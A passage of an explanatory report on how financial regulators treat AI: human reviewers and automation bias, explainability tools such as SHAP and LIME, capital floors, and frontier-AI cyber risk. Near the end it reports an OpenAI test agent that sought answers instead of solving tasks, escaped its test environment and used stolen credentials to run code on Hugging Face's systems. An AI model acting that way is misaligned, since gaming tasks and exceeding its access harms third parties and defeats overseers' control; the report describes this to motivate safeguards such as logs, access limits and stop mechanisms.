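The task force's chairman, Bill Foster, wondered whether policymakers were starting to ask more of AI than of people. He observed that witnesses wanted diverse training data, yet nobody had ever required a bank officer to have a minimum number of friends of different races. Cooper answered that whatever would be illegal discrimination by a person should be illegal when an AI system does it. That is close to the common standard that Prenio and Yong had proposed, but it leaves open how well people would do if tested against it.

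### How good a check is a human reviewer?

Authorities generally expected a person in or on the loop to guard against unfair results. Suppose Ana's insurer issues 2,000 quotes a day and has five people to review them. In a seven-hour day, each reviewer has about a minute for each of 400 quotes. If one quote in a hundred is badly wrong, each reviewer will see only four bad ones a day and could easily start approving everything.

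David Hardoon, a former chief data officer of the Monetary Authority of Singapore, wrote the Singaporean principles that Prenio and Yong reviewed. In *The 'human exception' in AI governance*, Hardoon (2026) now argues that regulators examine algorithms closely but trust the people who work alongside them by default, even though people get tired and have biases and conflicts of interest. He would judge both by the same measurements, including bias audits and real-time fatigue monitoring for staff, and he accepts that many employees would resist. His article is an opinion piece and presents no original data.

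An experiment on lending and hiring supports part of his case. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues gave 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany recommendations from an AI system that was either programmed to be fair or discriminatory. Participants were equally likely to follow either version. Human oversight did not prevent discrimination by the unfair system. According to the European Commission's summary, the fair system reduced gender bias but did not remove it, because participants' own biases still affected their choices. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough and may even perpetuate discrimination.

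Automation bias, the psychologists' term for the tendency to defer to a machine, predates current AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 1999 study of flight crews who cross-checked less when an automated system was present. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems and mentions automation bias by name, as Laux and Ruschemeier discuss in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025).

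Other evidence is more favorable to human reviewers. In a study of recruiting, *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), recruiters who vetted an AI system's suggestions produced shortlists that were fairer between women and men than the suggestions themselves. The shortlists were fairest when recruiters also searched by hand after vetting the list. This result may not carry over to insurance, because recruiters probably have more time than someone checking hundreds of quotes. In lending, HIIG, a Berlin research institute, found human judgment indispensable in ambiguous cases. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) gives examples of what a loan officer might consider, such as a recent job change or a temporary hardship.

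Prenio and Yong had anticipated much of the objection. They warned that a reviewer may accept a model's result to avoid justifying a different view, and cited the French supervisor's point that someone who overrules a correct result could be held liable. People may also introduce their own bias, and Prenio and Yong saw "some irony" in using humans as a safeguard against results that reflect human flaws. They also expected firms to struggle to pay for enough reviewers without losing the savings from automation.

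Their case for keeping people involved therefore rests mainly on responsibility. They wrote that people also make biased decisions but "can be held unambiguously accountable". This works best at the top of a firm, and they acknowledged that accountability is less clear lower down. If a model systematically refuses loans to black applicants in one postcode, the fault could lie with the developer, the head of credit or the chief executive. Accountability also does little for Ana if nobody notices that her premium is wrong.

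Regulators have since moved towards responsibility for the whole process. Executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, consider human checks on individual outputs inadequate for generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content), according to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes another option, which is to divide the work. In its hiring example, a manager assesses individual cases, a technician monitors results across groups and compliance officers investigate reported problems. At Ana's insurer, the technician would be most likely to spot the 500 overcharged customers, since no single quote would reveal the pattern.

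Firms can also measure how well their reviewers perform. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes counting how often reviewers catch or accept a machine's error, change a correct result or refer an unclear case. Banks already do part of this when they track overrides of their credit models under the Basel rules. Prenio and Yong described that practice as a difference between traditional models and AI, but extending it to the people who review AI decisions would address much of Hardoon's complaint.

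## 2024 and 2025: generative AI and models that are hard to explain

ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, about a year after Yong's testimony, and banks and insurers soon began experimenting with generative AI. In December 2024 Yong and Prenio updated their 2021 paper with Juan Carlos Crisanto of the BIS and Cris Benson Leuterio of the Philippine central bank. The four reviewed newer guidance from Brazil, China, the European Union, Qatar, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, and talked to financial firms. They concluded that AI mostly made existing risks worse. In September 2025 Yong and Prenio published a paper with Restoy and Fernando Pérez-Cruz on one of those risks, models whose results nobody can properly explain.

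### Mostly familiar risks

Crisanto and colleagues reviewed many problems that AI could cause at financial firms and found that they fit risk categories supervisors already used, such as insurance risk, credit risk and operational risk. For example, an insurer whose model learned from old claims may charge too little once a new disease spreads. A bank that feeds its model bad data may underestimate how many borrowers will default. If many firms buy AI from one supplier, a failure there could disrupt all of them at once. AI could heighten some existing risks, especially where a model was hard to explain or its data were biased, but firms' use of it did not yet appear to create new ones.

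The finding partly reflected firms' cautious use of AI. Most applications were for internal efficiency, such as summarising documents. Chatbots and fraud detection were also common. HSBC estimated that its AI tool identified two to four times as much suspicious activity as its old system while raising 60% fewer alerts. Few firms let generative AI deal with customers or make high-risk decisions. The paper described the data on AI use in finance as "anecdotal at best".

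They tied two problems to generative AI in particular. The first is hallucination, in which a model gives a false or inappropriate answer. They cited an estimate that language models did this 1.4% to 4.2% of the time, so a chatbot answering 10,000 questions a day at those rates would get 140 to 420 wrong. It might also give two customers different answers to the same question, because the models choose words partly at random. The second problem is anthropomorphism, or treating a model as human. Ana, the driver in the earlier example, might believe a chatbot's mistaken account of her policy because the chatbot has a pleasant voice and seems to understand her.

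### Why few authorities had written rules for AI

Of the authorities covered in the paper, only the Qatar Central Bank and several US state insurance regulators had issued regulations specifically on financial firms' use of AI. Under Qatar's guideline, the person overseeing a high-risk system must have the means to interrupt it, such as a stop button.

Most other authorities saw little need for separate AI rules because existing requirements on governance, risk management and consumer protection broadly covered the five themes of the 2021 paper. Financial authorities also prefer rules that apply whatever technology a firm uses, and a broad definition of AI can include statistical models that insurers have used for decades. In an OECD survey of 49 jurisdictions in early 2024, most respondents planned no new rules on AI in finance. Crisanto and colleagues acknowledged that, without new rules,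 firms may hold back investment until they know what regulators will restrict.

They used credit and insurance underwriting as an example to see where existing rules might fall short in practice. Underwriting is a core business of banks and insurers, firms were using more AI for it, and mistakes can hurt both the firm and the customer. The EU's AI Act also classes credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance for individuals as high-risk, though not motor insurance like Ana's. The obligations that come with this classification have since been delayed. GFTN's *The Governance of Agentic AI and Frontier Models in Financial Services* (2026) reports Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, as saying that they would apply to standalone systems from December 2027 instead of August 2026.

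The exercise produced six areas in which authorities might need to clarify their rules or write new ones:

- On governance, firms need to settle who answers for a model at each stage of its life and when a person must intervene.
- On skills, directors and staff have to know enough about AI to challenge it, and supervisors do too.
- On model risk, authorities could define explainability and set out what to look for in a technique for explaining models.
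- On data, firms should check for bias and make sure they collect and use data lawfully. Esposito (2026) summarises a later BIS paper devoted to data risks from AI.
- On new players, a technology company may deal with the customer while a bank makes the credit decision, leaving it unclear who owes the customer an explanation.
- On third-party providers, a few technology companies supply both cloud computing and AI, which strengthens the case for overseeing them directly.

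Relying on suppliers is especially difficult because existing rules hold a firm responsible for whatever it buys. If Ana's insurer builds its pricing on another company's language model, it can document its own adjustments but may not be able to tell her how the underlying model affected her premium. Technology companies have proposed that each side be responsible for what it controls. Crisanto and colleagues weren't sure this would be enough, and expected customers to blame the insurer no matter who built the model.

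### Explainability in rules that rarely name it

*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) defines explainability as how far a firm can explain a model's output to a human, such as why it refused a loan. It defines interpretability as how far a person can understand the model's inner workings. These terms are not settled even within Yong's own work, as the 2024 paper followed a US standards agency that uses them more or less the other way round.

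The authors reviewed six sets of model risk guidelines from five countries: Canada (then a draft), Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States (two sets). Only a couple explicitly mention explainability, but a firm would struggle to follow any of them if it couldn't explain its models. Under many of them, directors should understand models well enough to challenge them. Developers have to document a model's logic, assumptions and limitations, and independent validators have to judge whether its design is sound. Under the 2011 US guidance, staff should also be able to question a model's assumptions when its results don't seem to make sense.

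All this is manageable with a simple formula, where anyone can see that each extra year of age lowers the premium by four francs. It is much harder with a neural network with thousands of interacting parameters, or a large language model with billions. Under the guidelines, firms should also check riskier models more closely, and complexity counts as a source of risk. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that the demand for explanations is therefore strongest for the models that are hardest to explain.

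Models from outside suppliers are even harder to explain. In a 2024 British survey, half the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used because it came from third parties. Authorities handle this differently. The Emirati central bank considers a model unfit for purpose if the firm doesn't fully understand it. Japan's regulator accepts validation based on the best information available, and US guidance lets banks rely more on comparing the model with others and testing how its output changes with its inputs.

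### How Shapley values and LIME work

If a model is too complex to read, a firm can still study how it behaves. One popular method, SHAP, uses Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s to divide a joint gain among the people who produced it. For an insurance premium, SHAP takes the difference between one customer's price and the average and divides it among facts about that customer.

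Ana pays 900 francs and the average customer pays 600. Suppose the model uses only her driving record and her postcode, and produces these prices:

| Information about Ana in the model | Premium in francs |
|---|---|
| Neither factor | 600 |
| Driving record only | 700 |
| Postcode only | 720 |
| Both factors | 900 |

If the driving record goes in first, it adds 100 francs and the postcode then adds 200. If the postcode goes in first, it adds 120 and the driving record adds 180. A factor's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the possible orders:

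- Driving record: (100 + 180) / 2 = 140 francs
- Postcode: (200 + 120) / 2 = 160 francs

Together they account for exactly the 300 francs that Ana pays above the average. The order matters because the model adds 80 francs for the combination of her driving and her postcode, and the method splits that amount equally between the two.

Thirty factors would have more than a billion combinations, so the software usually estimates the averages. It also needs a way to treat a factor as unknown, and often fills in values from other customers. This can produce customer profiles that rarely occur in reality, such as a farmer in a remote village with the driving record of a city courier.

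LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, makes perhaps a thousand slightly altered copies of Ana's file, with a few more hard stops in one and a lower mileage in another, and runs each through the model. It then fits a simple formula to the resulting prices, giving the most weight to the copies closest to her actual file. The formula might show that each extra hard stop per 100 kilometres adds 15 francs to the price for drivers like her. It may not hold for drivers who are very different from her.

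Ana would probably rather know how to pay less. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think a counterfactual, meaning the smallest change that would have altered the result, may suit ordinary customers better. For instance, her insurer could tell her that she would have paid 750 francs if she had braked hard half as often.

### Why an explanation can be wrong

These methods describe a model from the outside, and may not match what it does. Suppose the insurer's model adds 150 francs for anyone who drives more than 20,000 kilometres a year. Ana drives 19,900, so she avoids the surcharge. Many of LIME's altered copies will exceed 20,000 kilometres, however, and the fitted formula may then show mileage as a major influence on her price. Mileage may hardly appear in the explanation for an otherwise identical neighbour who drives 15,000 kilometres, even though the model charges them both the same premium.

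Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list this sort of inaccuracy and instability among the main limitations. They add that an explanation may not hold for a wider group of customers, and that there is no accepted measure of whether one is correct or complete. A plausible explanation can also mislead. For example, an insurer that wanted to play down the role of postcodes could try several techniques and report the one that made the effect look smallest, and a supervisor would have trouble proving it wrong. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that firms may need several methods for a complex model, which makes such selection harder if the supervisor sees all of them.

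Many language models can now write out their reasoning before they answer, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that this text does not necessarily reflect how the model reached its conclusion. In 2025 Anthropic researchers partly traced the intermediate steps inside one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. A bank that licenses a language model also doesn't know how the developer trained it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think this may limit such models to low-risk work.

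### Accepting less explanation for better performance

If a supervisor forbids models that a firm can't explain, a lender forced to use a weaker model will refuse some people who would have repaid and lend to others who won't. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would first ask developers to justify a complex model over a simpler one by showing how much better it predicts in a variety of scenarios.

They also suggest that authorities could allow a model that falls short of the explainability standard if its performance is "unambiguously and significantly better" than that of simpler models. The shortfall would have to be limited, and authorities would consider how risky the use was. The firm would also need safeguards, such as frequent stability tests (perhaps by outside testers), tighter data controls, human oversight, and circuit breakers that halt the model automatically in extreme conditions. If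 the use could seriously harm customers or the firm, the firm would have to be ready to stop using the model as soon as flaws appeared.

Not everyone accepts that a firm must give up explainability to get accuracy. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions call for models that people can understand from the start. She reasoned that if an explanation matched a black box perfectly, nobody would need the black box. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite her on how explanations can misrepresent a model, and their footnotes also contain some support for her broader case. Canada's banking supervisor and the Global Risk Institute noted in 2023 that complex models may not always predict better than interpretable ones. Alonso-Robisco and co-authors proposed constraining a credit model's logic during training to improve both its predictions and its interpretability. By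 one estimate in the Pérez-Cruz paper, though, people can follow only about seven rules at once, so even a readable model such as a decision tree is too complex to follow in practice if it has 200 branches.

Requiring a complex model to outperform a simpler one answers part of Rudin's objection, as long as the simpler model is good. A firm that wants its complex model approved has little reason to build the best simpler model it can, so the supervisor would need to check the simpler model too.

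The proposal also works better where mistakes show up quickly. Ana's insurer will find out within a year or two whether its motor premiums cover its claims. A model that estimates losses in the worst year out of 200 may never be properly tested, and it seems hard to show that such a model is unambiguously better.

### Limits for capital models

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find it "trickier" to deal with complex AI in models that calculate regulatory capital, where it may not meet existing requirements. Banning it would discourage firms from developing models that might measure risk well. As a compromise, they suggest allowing complex AI only for certain risks and exposures, or limiting how far it can lower the capital requirement.

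Basel III, the current global capital standards for banks, already includes a limit of this kind, called an output floor. A bank's capital requirement depends on its risk-weighted assets, and using its own models can't reduce that total below 72.5% of what the standard methods give. If the standard methods give 100 and the bank's models give 60, the bank has to use 72.5. If they give 80, it can use 80. The authors propose a stricter floor for complex AI models but don't name a figure. If the floor were 85%, the bank would have to use 85 in both cases.

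An authority can apply a capital floor without understanding the model, but the floor applies to good and bad models alike. If the bank needed only 60 in capital, it now holds more than it needs, and if it needed 110, it is still short.

In July 2025, the IAIS addressed similar questions for insurers in a paper on how its core principles apply to AI. As Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise it, supervisors should require meaningful explanations, especially where a system materially affects customers or solvency. Insurers could use complex models only to check more traditional ones, or use them with tools such as Shapley values and LIME. If the risks are high or the tools inadequate, insurers could consider a simpler model. The IAIS also accepts extra controls and human oversight where a highly complex system can't be explained as well as desired. Its advice favours simpler models more than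 the FSI paper does.

### Does frontier AI change the picture?

The 2024 and 2025 papers are mainly about AI that banks and insurers choose to use. In 2026 attention turned to what attackers could do with frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. In a letter dated 28 August to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors, Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), said the most immediate concern about frontier AI was its effect on cyber risk (FSB, 2026). He wrote that it might alter "the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*. He also warned that many countries have no system for managing the deployment of advanced models, Phoebe Seers of Reuters reported. His previous two letters had focused instead on matters such as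 the Middle East conflict and private credit, according to Central Banking's *Bailey warns AI could crash global financial system*.

The letter does not contradict the 2024 finding, which concerned the risks of firms' own use of AI. Attackers can use AI against a bank that uses none itself. The 2024 paper also listed cyber attacks and dependence on a few suppliers among the known risks, but its evidence on how capable attackers might become was soon out of date. It cited a British government report from 2024 that found no substantial evidence that general-purpose AI could automate sophisticated cyber tasks.

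Yong's next paper on AI, *When machines attack* (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026), came out on 9 September 2026, less than two weeks after Bailey's letter. It reports an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the length of cyber tasks frontier models can reliably complete was doubling about every 4.7 months. One of the institute's tests is a 32-step break-in to a simulated company network, which would take a human expert 14 to 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, the model discussed in the cyber insurance paper, completed it in six out of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't prove that the model could break into a well-protected bank.

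In July 2026, OpenAI was testing an agent on hacking exercises with its normal safeguards relaxed. The agent looked for the answers instead of working them out. It escaped its test environment through a previously unknown flaw, inferred that the AI platform Hugging Face might hold the solutions, and used stolen credentials and other flaws to run code on Hugging Face's systems.

Crisanto, Currat and Yong still conclude that the foundations of cyber resilience remain the same, but that firms have to carry out established practices much faster. In 2025 organisations fully repaired only 26% of the critical flaws that the US cyber security agency identified, down from 38% the year before. The IMF's *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (2026) also emphasises speed and the "blast radius" of a breach, meaning how far the damage spreads through shared suppliers and systems.

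Some events in the September paper are less familiar. The OpenAI agent had no malicious goal, and a bank's own agent might cross similar boundaries while carrying out an ordinary task. The authors call for activity logs, limits on agents' access to tools and data, human approval for high-impact actions and a reliable way to stop an agent. Qatar had already required similar measures for high-risk systems. In 2024 Yong and his co-authors had described the idea that generative models can think or reason as a false impression, and by 2026 he was writing about models that carry out long attacks with little human help.

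Export controls have added to the risk of depending on suppliers. On 12 June 2026, a US export control led Anthropic to disable two of its models for all non-US citizens, and access returned on 1 July. A foreign bank that relied on either model could have lost it for almost three weeks without any technical failure. Australia's prudential regulator now lists "sovereign access" among the risks of frontier AI.

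Bailey also asked governments to support the safe release of models, which existing financial rules largely do not cover. A supervisor can tell a bank to fix its software sooner, but it generally cannot control when an AI company releases a model that can find the flaws. The FSB, whose decisions are not binding, is considering what it can do within its mandate. In June 2026 it opened a consultation on *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026).
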